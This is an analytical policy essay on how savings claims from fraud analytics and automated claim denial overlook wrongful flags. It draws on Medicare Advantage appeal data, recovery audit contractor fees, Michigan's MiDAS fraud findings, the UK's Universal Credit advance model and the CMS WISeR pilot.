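The UK's Government Digital Service believes that data analytics could save up to £6 billion a year. According to the National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025), officials took the savings from one use of analytics at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most benefits, and applied them to an estimate of fraud and error across the whole government. The auditors put that loss at £55 billion to £81 billion for 2023–24, so a saving of £6 billion would be 7 to 11 percent of it.

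The estimate leaves out the cost and effort of achieving the savings, and the auditors advise caution. One example from benefits is a weak basis for predicting what analytics would save on payments to suppliers, where the errors and records are different. If the department stopped valid claims by mistake and counted them as savings, the estimate repeats that error.

The National Audit Office also repeats returns that public bodies report themselves, including 15 to 1 at Network Rail, which runs the railway tracks, and 3 to 1 at the health service's counter-fraud authority. Its summary does not count the valid claims or payments that the tools flagged. It recommends a shared library of fraud controls that would show the return on investment other public bodies had achieved with each one. Its only recommendation about the effects on different groups of customers is that the government encourage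 public bodies to report them.

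## Appeal records: what overturned denials can and cannot show

An insurer often learns that it refused a valid request only when someone appeals, so appeal records are an obvious place to look for the errors that savings totals leave out. Medicare Advantage insurers report theirs every year. In 2024 they denied 7.7 percent of nearly 53 million prior authorization requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals at least partly succeeded. KFF found that more than eight in ten appeals succeeded in every year since 2019.

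The 80.7 percent figure covers only the roughly 470,000 denials that were appealed. The other 3.6 million were never appealed, so the figure does not show that four in five of all denials were wrong.

### The range that appeal figures allow

Let a be the share of all denials that people appeal, and o the share of those appeals that succeed. (In the savings formula, the same letters covered only wrongful denials.) Suppose for now that every appeal ends in the correct decision. Then a × o of all denials were wrongful. The unappealed denials, a share of 1 − a, might all have been correct or might all have been wrongful. The true share of wrongful denials therefore lies between:

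a × o and a × o + (1 − a)

If people appeal 10 percent of denials and win 80 percent of the appeals, and the appeals are decided correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8 percent, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98 percent, if every unappealed denial was wrong. The 2024 figures give a range of 9 to 98 percent.

If people who don't appeal have weaker cases than people who do, at most a share o of the unappealed denials can be wrongful. The ceiling then becomes a × o + (1 − a) × o, which equals o. In the example, it falls from 98 to 80 percent, and the floor stays at 8 percent.

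Newer figures on care after a hospital stay show how little can be learned from the overturn rate alone. They come from two reports by the health department's inspector general on 19 insurers in June 2024. According to PALTmed (2026), those insurers cover 29.3 million people, about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) deals with skilled nursing facilities, and the companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, deals with long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation. The last two columns below are calculated with the formulas above.

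| Service | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Wrongful share of denials, if appeals are always right | Ceiling, if unappealed cases are weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% | 95% |
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% | 81% |

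Skilled nursing has by far the highest overturn rate, but insurers denied few of those requests. If appeal decisions are always right, insurers wrongly refused at least 2 of every 100 requests for skilled nursing, 7 for rehabilitation, and 8 for long-term hospitals. Ranking the services by overturn rate would reverse this order.

### When appeals reach the wrong answer

Overturned denials give a minimum count of wrongful denials only if every reversal corrects a mistake. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sent a document that was missing the first time. The insurer may have applied its rules correctly to the file it had, even though the patient was entitled to the treatment. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether one is measuring the employee's decision or the insurer's savings. The employee who read the incomplete file did nothing wrong, but any savings from the denial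 were still money the insurer owed for valid care.

Insurers may also reverse a denial regardless of its merits. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that an insurer that expects few appeals might prefer to concede the ones it gets. This could explain part of the 95 percent reversal rate for skilled nursing. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed skilled nursing denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A rate that high could mean that nearly all the appealed denials were wrong, or that the company doesn't defend them.

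Appeal results also depend on who decides. The American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026) reports figures from Acentra, an outside organization that hears appeals when a plan stops paying for a patient's skilled nursing. Acentra sided with the patient in 48 percent of the Medicare Advantage cases. That figure is not directly comparable with the 95 percent, because stopping care is a different decision from refusing admission, but an outside reviewer may well be less generous than an insurer trying to protect its rating.

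The overturn rate for inpatient rehabilitation denials ranged from 14 to 86 percent across insurers. Some of that spread may be due to chance, since Healthcare Brew's *Medicare Advantage organizations denying long-term rehab care at high rates* counts only 3,295 rehabilitation appeals in total. The rest could come from differences in the original denials or in how insurers handle appeals, and the overturn rate alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

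Appeals can also wrongly uphold denials, which makes the floor too low. As in the earlier example of the lost payslip, a person with a valid claim can lose an appeal because they lack the documents to prove it. If appeals can err in both directions, neither the floor nor the ceiling is reliable, and the appeal figures alone are compatible with any share of wrongful denials.

The lower ceiling also assumes that people who don't appeal have weaker cases. A doctor who knows that a request was poor has little reason to fight for it, but some people with good cases are too ill to appeal, don't know that they can, or pay for the treatment themselves. In the 2026 figures, insurers refused nursing home residents' requests for skilled care 40 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. A resident with dementia and no relatives nearby may have a strong case but nobody to file the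 appeal.

### Reading the denied files again

The HHS Office of Inspector General had already avoided these problems once by sampling denials instead of appeals. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), it asked 15 of the largest insurers, which covered nearly 80 percent of Medicare Advantage members, to list every denial they issued from June 1 to June 7, 2019.

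From about 283,000 denials, the investigators drew a random sample of 250 denials of prior authorization and 250 denials of payment for care patients had already received. To reduce paperwork for the insurers with the most denials, they sampled proportionally fewer of those insurers' cases and weighted the results to compensate. After they removed duplicates and other entries that weren't real denials, 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials remained.

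Experts in Medicare's billing and coverage rules compared each file with the rules the insurer cited. If the case turned on whether the patient needed the treatment, a physician read the medical records. One physician could confirm that the treatment was unnecessary, but three had to agree before the investigators accepted that it was necessary, so any bias in this procedure probably favored the insurers.

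The investigators estimated that 13.3 percent of the refused prior authorizations met Medicare's coverage rules (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent). One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the physicians found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. Another insurer refused a bladder treatment for lack of records that it already had on file. For refused payments, the estimate was 18.1 percent (11.7 to 26.8 percent).

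The 13.3 percent is far below the overturn rate, which the inspector general had earlier found to be about 75 percent for 2014 to 2016. So on average, unappealed denials were much better founded than appealed ones, which supports the assumption that people who don't appeal have weaker cases. But there were far more unappealed denials, so they still contained most of the mistakes. The investigators estimated that the insurers wrongly denied 1,631 prior authorizations that week and reversed only 343 of them within three months. In the sample, the insurers reversed every wrongful denial that anyone appealed.

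There is also slight evidence that some reversals went to requests that did not initially meet the rules. In 2018, insurers overturned about 86,000 of 1.5 million prior authorization denials (nearly 6 percent) after appeals. In the 2019 sample, only 2.8 percent of denials were both wrongful and reversed within three months. The difference may come from new evidence or from insurers conceding, but the interval around the 2.8 percent reaches 5.7 percent, so chance could account for most of it.

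Unlike appeal records, a re-reviewed random sample can show what share of denials were wrong, because every denial has a known chance of selection, whether or not the patient complained. The reviewers also apply one standard to every file and have no rating to protect. Re-reviewing 247 files narrowed the share to a range of about 10 percentage points. The appeal records for 4.1 million denials leave a range of 89 points, even if every appeal decision is assumed to be correct.

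In the 2022 review, investigators saw only the records that insurers sent, and physicians had to use their judgment. Too many files lacked prices for anyone to estimate the cost of the wrongful denials. The sample also could not include treatment that doctors never requested because they expected a refusal.

The standard for calling a denial improper was also open to dispute. In one case, an insurer required an x-ray before it would approve a CT scan, although Medicare has no general rule requiring other tests first. CMS said that insurers could add their own criteria if these were evidence-based and did not contradict Medicare's, so the investigators could not tell whether CMS would call every denial in the 13.3 percent improper. Since June 2023, a rule has required insurers to follow the same criteria as traditional Medicare, so repeating the review might produce a different share.

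The 2022 review, which examined denials from 2019, still appears to be the latest of its kind. The 2026 reports analyze rates of denial and reversal. CMS checks a sample of denials in its yearly audits of insurers but does not calculate what share were inappropriate. Reversals also come too late to undo the delay. For the three kinds of care in the table, an initial denial delayed the patient's transfer by five to six days on average, and many members pay a daily charge while they wait in the hospital.

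### Contractors paid from what they recover

Medicare Advantage insurers gain indirectly from a denial, since Medicare pays them a fixed monthly sum per member. Recovery audit contractors, companies that re-examine claims traditional Medicare has already paid, gain more directly. CMS pays other claim reviewers based on their costs, but GAO notes that the law requires it to pay these contractors contingency fees out of the overpayments they recover. ICD10monitor's *General Question for the Week of January 16, 2017* (2017) put the base fees at 9 to 12.5 percent of the amount recovered, and 14 to 17.5 percent for medical equipment.

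A contractor also earns the fee when it finds that Medicare paid too little, which gives it some reason to look for errors in both directions. Underpayments are a small share of the errors corrected, by dollar value. Medicare collected $2.39 billion in overpayments and repaid $173.1 million in underpayments in fiscal year 2014, according to Medtrade's summary of CMS's report.

CMS first tried the arrangement in a three-year demonstration that ended in March 2008. A contractor had to return its fee if the hospital won its appeal at the first level, but kept the fee if the hospital won only at a later level. Part B Insider's *RACs Can No Longer Keep Fees After Losing Appeals, CMS Says* reported that contractors in the permanent program must return the fee after losing at any level. According to GAO's *Medicare Recovery Audit Contracting*, hospitals and doctors had complained that the original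 terms encouraged contractors to be aggressive.

The refund helps less than it seems to. Suppose a contractor with a 10 percent fee rejects a valid $10,000 claim and earns $1,000. If 8 percent of such findings end in a reversal, as in the example above, the average wrongful finding still earns the contractor $920. For wrongful findings to lose money on average, the contractor would have to pay a penalty for each reversal, on top of the refund, of more than 11.5 times the fee. If hospitals overturned half of the wrongful findings, a penalty just above the fee itself would be enough. (This ignores what the contractor spends on reviewing claims and defending its findings.)

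Totals published before appeals are finished have the same weakness. In 2006, CMS reported that the contractors in the demonstration had identified $303.5 million in improper payments, and it called them "a viable and useful tool". GAO points out that this figure left out the results of appeals that were still pending or filed later. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program* gives the final total for the demonstration as $693.6 million returned to Medicare.

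The 2014 figures show that the contractors returned $1.6 billion to Medicare's trust funds after fees, running costs and amounts overturned on appeal. That total doesn't show how much was subtracted for reversals, and it leaves out part of the cost of handling appeals. Wrongful findings also count as savings while their appeals are pending. The Washington Times (2014) reported that about 460,000 appeals were waiting for an administrative law judge, the third of five levels of appeal, and that providers sometimes waited more than two years to get their money back.

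Recovery audits contributed heavily to the Medicare appeals backlog, according to JD Supra's *As Medicare Audit Season Approaches*. A federal judge ordered the health department to cut the backlog by 30 percent within about a year. The department had informally held back new audits during the lawsuit.

### The dispute over judges' reversals

CMS later postponed the fee. The law firm Nelson Hardiman described new contracts under which a contractor collects its fee only after a challenge has passed the second level of appeal. The firm cited an analyst who expected contractors to respond by asking for fees of about 20 percent.

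The Federation of American Hospitals' *Medicare Recovery Audit Contractor Program* argued that the delay in paying contractors was too short, because the first two levels of appeal often uphold denials and a contractor would usually collect its fee before a judge had seen the case. The federation also wanted penalties for contractors whose denials judges overturned.

A judge can overturn a denial even when the contractor applied the rules as instructed. Contractors have to follow CMS's written guidance. Medicare's appeal regulations tell judges to give that guidance substantial deference, but a judge may depart from it.

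Missing paperwork can also explain why a denial was overturned. *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, attributes 68 percent of improper payments in traditional Medicare to insufficient or missing documentation. If a hospital finds the missing record and wins its appeal, the contractor's original denial may still have been correct based on the file it had.

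These are fair reasons for not treating every reversal as the contractor's mistake. They are also reasons not to assume that a denial upheld on appeal was correct. The company that handles a claim's first appeal also processes Medicare's claims in that region and collects the debt, and it works from the same CMS guidance as the contractor. When it upholds a denial, that may show only that both followed the guidance. If the patient needed the treatment and the hospital provided it, the recovered money was not a saving on an invalid claim, even if the contractor did its job properly.

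The contract terms have moved some of these disputes to an earlier stage. CMS's *Statement of Work* (2025) lets contractors review only topics that CMS has approved, and they must post each topic online 14 days before starting. After a finding, the contractor must wait 30 days before sending the claim for collection. During that time the hospital can send more documents, which the contractor must read, and a hospital doctor can talk to the contractor's medical director.

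Sorting out missing records in those 30 days spares hospitals an appeal. It also keeps the denials that are easiest to overturn out of the appeal statistics, so the overturn rate could fall even if the contractors' initial reviews don't improve.

The contractors' work has also shrunk. MedPAC reports that they identified $227.8 million in savings in fiscal year 2024, less than a tenth of the 2014 total, on narrow topics such as drugs in multidose vials. Neither total shows how accurate the contractors were. For fiscal year 2021, CMS published outcomes at four levels of appeal and an accuracy score for each contractor. An accuracy score can cover findings that no hospital contested, if an independent reviewer draws the claims at random and reads the whole file.

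## Re-examined cases: how many flags were wrong and how long payment was held

In 2016 and 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed the fraud findings it had made with MiDAS, including tens of thousands that nobody had appealed. Few agencies have checked their flags so widely, and the results can be compared with both the savings claims and the appeal records for the same system.

### What Michigan expected from MiDAS

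MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, went live in October 2013 and replaced a mainframe about 30 years old. Charette (2018) reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency wanted to pay only people who deserved benefits and to answer claims faster. It also planned to cut more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. According to Gilman, the layoffs eliminated nearly the whole fraud investigation unit.

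The system arrived on time and under budget, and the agency soon declared it a success. The number of people suspected of fraud rose to about five times the old average. The agency said the system was finding fraud that the old one had missed, but the rise could also have come from a lower standard for calling something fraud.

### From a wage mismatch to a seized tax refund

MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. A 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, describes what happened after MiDAS found one. The ruling came in a suit against companies that worked on the system.

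MiDAS first sent claimants a questionnaire, which they had to answer within 10 days if they used electronic correspondence or 14 if they used paper. Those who missed the deadline were by default found guilty of knowingly misleading the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also produced a fraud finding, even if the claimant wrote that she had not meant to give false information. The software could not judge intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

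MiDAS searched up to six years of records, so many of the accused had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to check their online accounts. Gilman, relying on an earlier appeals ruling, writes that the agency sent no emails or letters telling them to look. But according to the 2020 ruling, one plaintiff did receive email alerts and admitted deleting some because she no longer claimed benefits. The agency mailed another plaintiff's questionnaires to an address she had left.

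After a fraud finding, the claimant got two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but neither explained why it thought the claimant had lied. A third document demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices didn't mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. If nobody appealed, MiDAS sent a demand with interest, then had the claimant's tax refunds intercepted. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency garnished the claimant's wages.

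Many of the mismatches arose because employers often reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks. For example, a cook who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and correctly claimed $300 a week for the other seven would seem to have been working for $500 a week throughout the claim. The agency could demand the $2,100 back and add a penalty of $8,400.

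The consulting firm CSG Government Solutions had recommended spreading wages this way when the employer didn't respond and the claimant had no credible records. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. It suggested offering fewer questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud.

The agency left out safeguards that CSG had recommended. The firm had advised stating the facts behind the accusation and making clear that a response was required. It had also recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed, although an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

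The companies argued in court that agency staff had taken part in the plaintiffs' cases. Staff did make some of the findings in this period, but under the same rules, which required a finding of fraud if a questionnaire went unanswered. One plaintiff's file also cast doubt on how much staff had done. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided her case, but the file had the mark of an automatic step beside changes made seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

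### How many of the findings were wrong

The best-known figure for MiDAS is that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, upholding 1,462 and overturning 20,965. The computer had decided the reviewed cases alone, and they were the ones the agency got to first, so the 93 percent does not come from a random sample.

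Accounts differ on who did this review. A federal appeals court, which Gilman quotes in a footnote, credited the state's Auditor General. But Gielczyk (2019), in *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*, a brief for the Michigan House of Representatives, names the unemployment agency, as do the agency's own releases. The agency was under pressure from lawsuits and Congress, which may have given it reasons to reverse doubtful cases quickly, but it also had reasons to defend its earlier work.

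The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final counts in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. The reversal counts below are calculated from the agency's percentages, except in the first row.

| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer alone, first batch | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
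| Decided by computer alone, all | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All findings that nobody appealed | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

If the first batch is part of the 40,195, as it appears to be, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the computer's remaining decisions. The early figure was too high for the system as a whole. The 40,195 figure is the number of cases, although many accounts treat it as the number of people accused. All the cases in the period involved 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case.

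Cases that went to an investigator were reversed about half as often as those the computer decided alone. The investigators may account for some of that difference. The rest may come from which cases the agency referred, since a case with more evidence would be more likely both to reach an investigator and to be upheld on review.

### What the appeals had shown

The Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) had already found that judges affirmed only 8 percent of the fraud findings that came before them, compared with 21 percent of the agency's other decisions, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92 percent included dismissals, modifications and cases sent back to the agency, so the figure does not show that 92 percent of the people who appealed were innocent.

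Appeals settled 4,955 of the period's fraud findings, about 7 percent of the total, and overturned 92 percent of those. From these rates, the method used above for Medicare Advantage would put the share of wrong findings anywhere from 7 to 99 percent. The review narrowed that range by showing that the agency itself could not uphold 70 percent of the unappealed findings.

In Medicare Advantage, unappealed denials were much better founded than appealed ones, but in Michigan the unappealed findings were nearly as weak as the appealed ones. This is probably because many of the accused in Michigan didn't know about the finding until the appeal deadline had passed, so their failure to appeal doesn't suggest that they had a weak case.

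Gilman cites a Detroit Free Press investigation which found that agency managers had complained repeatedly to a top official of the hearing system, who then pressured judges seen as too critical of MiDAS. If the judges had given in, the overturn rate would have fallen without any improvement in the findings.

### What a reversal meant

A reversed fraud finding doesn't always mean the claim was valid. The agency says that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. If so, at most about 35 percent of the 62,784 findings concerned people who owed nothing.

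The agency's own interim figures make that statement hard to check. In May 2017, when the agency was partway through the cases with some staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave the reasons for 6,872 reversals:

| Reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| Agency had averaged wages over the quarter | 72% |
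| Staff reached the claimant and got new information | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision and was on file | 7.5% |
| No overpayment in the original case | 5% |
| Hearing system sent the case back | 0.5% |

The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers often didn't do. For most of these people, nobody established whether they had worked in the weeks they claimed. Some may have been overpaid, and others may have been owed the full amount. The second and third reasons are simpler. In more than a fifth of the reversals, the agency only had to contact the claimant or read mail it had received.

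The share of wrong flags depends on what a flag was supposed to show. About 70 percent of the unappealed findings did not hold up as accusations of fraud. Fewer were wrong as signs of an overpayment, but how many fewer can't be determined from the files. Someone who had been overpaid through an honest mistake still did not owe the penalty. On a $1,000 overpayment, the agency could demand $5,000, including a $4,000 penalty that the person should never have been charged.

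In one mixed case, the agency charged a plaintiff $32,748, of which $9,355 was the overpayment and nearly all the rest a penalty. She conceded that she had reported a wrong amount but said it was a mistake. In 2017, during her bankruptcy, she settled with the agency, admitting the alleged fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70, about a fifth of the original amount.

### How penalties swelled the agency's fund

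Penalties and interest go into an account that the agency administers. In the formula for reported savings given earlier, a wrongful denial adds at most the value of the claim, but a wrongful fraud finding with a fourfold penalty can bring in five times the disputed benefit.

Gielczyk's figures for the account run by fiscal year, each ending in September, so the 2013–14 year began as MiDAS started.

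| Fiscal year | Revenue | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | $16.7m | $3.1m |
| 2011–12 | $18.5m | $10.3m |
| 2012–13 | $26.7m | $35.1m |
| 2013–14 | $29.4m | $63.5m |
| 2014–15 | $47.7m | $110.0m |
| 2015–16 | $61.0m | $159.5m |
| 2016–17 | $31.2m | $159.9m |

The account held $35.1 million when MiDAS launched and $63.5 million a year later. It had last held $3 million two years before the launch, and its yearly revenue never exceeded $61.0 million. These numbers don't support a claim that appears in many descriptions of MiDAS. Charette writes that newly found fraud and the fines for it took the agency's funds from about $3 million to over $69 million in just over a year, and Gilman gives the same two figures as penalties collected per year.

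The balance also grew because the state spent only about $1 million a year of it from 2012 to 2015 while revenue kept coming in. Revenue is a better guide than the balance, and it more than doubled between 2012–13 and 2015–16, but it includes penalties and interest paid by employers who were late with their unemployment contributions. Gielczyk says nobody knows how much of the increase came from people wrongly accused of fraud.

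A 2015 law let the state spend the account, which took in penalties for unemployment fraud, on the wider department, including job training. The state put $15.6 million from it into a skilled trades program in 2015–16 and later used more to replace $14.5 million of ordinary tax funding in a single year. By 2018–19, programs unrelated to unemployment fraud depended partly on these penalties, and lawmakers had assigned $71.8 million from the account, about twice its expected revenue.

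A count of recovered dollars would miss most of the false accusations. By January 2017 the state had overturned 20,965 findings and repaid about $5.4 million to 2,571 people. In the interim figures from May, the agency owed a refund in only 13 percent of reversed cases, because in many of the others it had not collected anything.

The accusation could harm even people who had paid nothing. Gilman describes people whose credit was damaged and job seekers whose background checks showed a fraud finding. The extent of the harm is uncertain. Gilman's article puts the number of bankruptcies at more than a thousand in one passage and over 11,000 in another.

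### What Michigan did next, and how long it took

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, after nearly two years. A lawsuit by several residents and a Detroit legal center ended in early 2017 with an agreement, announced in the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). The state agreed to suspend collections on the automated findings and review them. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

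Michigan then changed its law so that the state may no longer base a fraud finding solely on a discrepancy a computer found. Lawmakers also sharply lowered the penalties and barred the agency from charging interest on overpayments caused by its own mistakes. These changes reduced both the chance of a wrong finding and the money the agency could make from one.

Correction was slow for people whose money the state had taken. Between May 2014 and July 2016, the state took $5,983.71 in tax refunds and wages from the plaintiff who settled for $6,793.70. Appeals were also slow, since the judges' backlog had passed 26,000 cases by April 2015.

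Compensation for the wider harm took longer still. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings stopped. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that only 8,205 people were eligible, of whom 3,206 filed claims. The Michigan Supreme Court had limited the case in 2019 to people whose first loss of money, such as a seized tax refund, came on or after March 9, 2015. Even if the entire settlement went to claimants, the average payment would be about $6,200.

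The settlement excluded people whom the agency had accused but never collected from, and people whose losses had started too early. The $20 million is therefore a poor measure of the harm from the errors, and the same is true of penalty revenue as a measure of what the system caught.

Gilman lists later disputes over timing. A 2022 suit on behalf of people who had to repay alleged overpayments before the agency had resolved their appeals led to a proposed $55 million settlement. Other claimants allege that the agency still improperly freezes benefits, violating the 2017 agreement.

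### The UK's model for Universal Credit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a repayable advance while they wait for their first regular payment. After the department began taking these requests online, the National Audit Office counted about 100,000 suspected false claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

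In 2021 the department introduced a machine-learning model that scores requests before payment. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) explains that a member of staff reviews the available information on the highest-scoring requests and approves or declines them. Unlike MiDAS, the model can't refuse anyone by itself.

The department's top official told Parliament in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is at most about £1.7 million a year. The department did not answer when reporters asked whether the model had saved more than it cost.

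The department argues in its defense that its controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud. It estimates losses on advances at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and zero to £60 million in 2024–25. Those ranges overlap, so the fall could be large or slight. The letter attributes this effect to all the controls together, and the model is only one of them.

Calculating the share of flags that were wrong requires the number of requests the model sent to staff, as well as the number rejected. The savings would be the same whether the model sent 10,000 or 70,000 requests to find those 7,000. If it sent 10,000, most of its flags were right. If it sent 70,000, nine in ten were wrong, and 63,000 people with valid requests waited for a review they didn't need.

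A department spokesperson told reporters that the model is "three times better at identifying fraud risk". Staff could test this claim by reviewing a random sample of requests as well as the model's referrals, and comparing the share they reject in each group. They should not know which requests came from the model, since a reviewer who expects fraud may look harder for it.

Even if the model's referrals are three times as likely to be fraudulent as random requests, most of them could be wrong. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. If a fraudulent advance is typically worth between £700 and £1,500, losses of £60 million would mean that at most 3 to 6 percent of advances were fraudulent. At three times that rate, at most 9 to 18 percent of referrals would be fraudulent, and more than four in five would be legitimate requests. The calculation is rough because it assumes that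 "three times better" is a comparison with random requests and that the remaining fraud is representative of fraud in the requests the model screens.

### The department's admission

In a fairness analysis published in July 2025, the department found that the model was more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it.

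The analysis also found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but that staff rejected the same share of referrals in both groups. This could somewhat reassure the department, because a model that singled out non-UK nationals for no reason should produce a higher share of mistaken referrals among them.

Even when staff reject the same share of referred requests in two groups, people with valid requests can be delayed more often in one group than in the other. Suppose 10,000 foreign nationals and 10,000 UK nationals request an advance, and the model refers 600 of the foreign nationals and 300 of the UK nationals. If staff reject a fifth of the referred requests in each group, 480 foreign nationals and 240 UK nationals with valid requests have to wait. In both groups 80 percent of the flags are wrong, but the false positive rate is about twice as high for foreign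 nationals.

All these comparisons count a referral as correct if staff rejected the request. Nobody appears to have re-examined the rejections, as Michigan did with its fraud findings, so a claimant whom staff wrongly turned down counts as a correct referral and adds to the £5 million. A further limit, according to the campaign group Amnesty International, is that the department could test for bias by age but lacked the data to do so for race or gender.

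Trendall reported in April 2026 that the department planned to publish an assessment of the model's effectiveness that year. The department withholds information in 17 fields of its public record on the model, including the quantity of data involved, on the ground that fraudsters could use it. That may be a good reason to hide which details raise a score, but it is a weak reason to hide how many people the model referred, how many of them staff paid and how long they waited. Claimants ask for an advance because they need money before their first regular payment, so even a correct approval can come too late to help.

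### Holding payments until someone has checked

Michigan used MiDAS to pursue money it had already paid, while the Universal Credit model is used to stop payments before they go out. Minnesota's recent fraud cases explain why many officials prefer to stop payments in advance. In *Learn from Minnesota*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Shuppy and Moller (2026) put the alleged thefts from three of the state's social programs at more than $1 billion. One site claimed to serve children 6,000 meals a day when about 40 children came. In all three programs, the government paid largely on the providers' word.

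Shuppy and Moller recommend more checks before payment, with closer scrutiny of new and high-risk providers. They also cite research suggesting that deterrence and better compliance could save at least twice as much as paying first and recovering the money later. Almost any check would catch a site with 40 children and 6,000 meals, and if the state never pays, it doesn't need an appeal or refund to settle the claim.

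Checking claims before payment reduces an agency's risk of losing money, but it makes honest providers wait to be paid. Suppose a state holds 1,000 claims of $1,000 for 30 days, then refuses 100 and pays the other 900. It can report $100,000 in averted spending, but providers with valid claims will have waited a month for $900,000. A small clinic that pays its staff every two weeks would have had to meet two payrolls without the money it was owed.

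The least targeted kind of hold stops payment to a whole program. In January 2026 the federal health department, citing fraud, froze $10 billion for child care and other social programs in five states, and judges then blocked the freeze. Gilman notes that the freeze affected states with no connection to the Minnesota crimes. Shuppy and Moller, who want tougher checks, also oppose crackdowns that punish legitimate recipients and providers.

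## Pilot records: Medicare contractors paid from averted spending

An insurer can also review a service before anyone provides it. Medicare Advantage plans do this routinely through prior authorization, but traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had required it for only a few services. On January 1, 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, that extends prior authorization to more services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company reviews the requests in each state, and CMS pays it a share of the averted spending. CMS has published the payment rule, so anyone can calculate what a company earns by refusing a valid request.

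### How a request moves through the pilot

The pilot covers 13 kinds of treatment, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, kyphoplasty (surgery for spinal fractures), arthroscopy for arthritic knees, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency chose treatments with published coverage rules and a history of fraud, waste, or overuse. It left out emergency care, inpatient-only care, and treatments whose delay would put patients at substantial risk.

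Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), doctors can ask for approval before treating a patient, and the company should normally answer within three days, or two if the case is urgent. They can instead treat the patient first and bill Medicare, and the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The doctor then has 45 days to send the medical records, and Medicare denies the claim if they don't arrive.

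The company's software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review any request before the company refuses it. The company can refuse a request because the treatment doesn't meet Medicare's rules or because the request contains technical errors.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway and bill Medicare, which will deny the claim. The doctor or the patient can appeal only after that denial, so someone must first risk the cost of the treatment. The doctor has to warn the patient before treatment that Medicare is unlikely to pay.

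### How CMS calculates the pay

A company earns nothing for approving a request. For each refusal that qualifies, CMS works out the payment in four steps:

1. It takes a regional benchmark, which is the average amount Medicare paid in the previous 12 months when patients in that state had the treatment. This includes most other services on the same day's bill but not the patient's share of the cost.
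2. It reduces the benchmark by the percentage of claims for the treatment that Medicare's regular contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since Medicare would have saved that money without the pilot.
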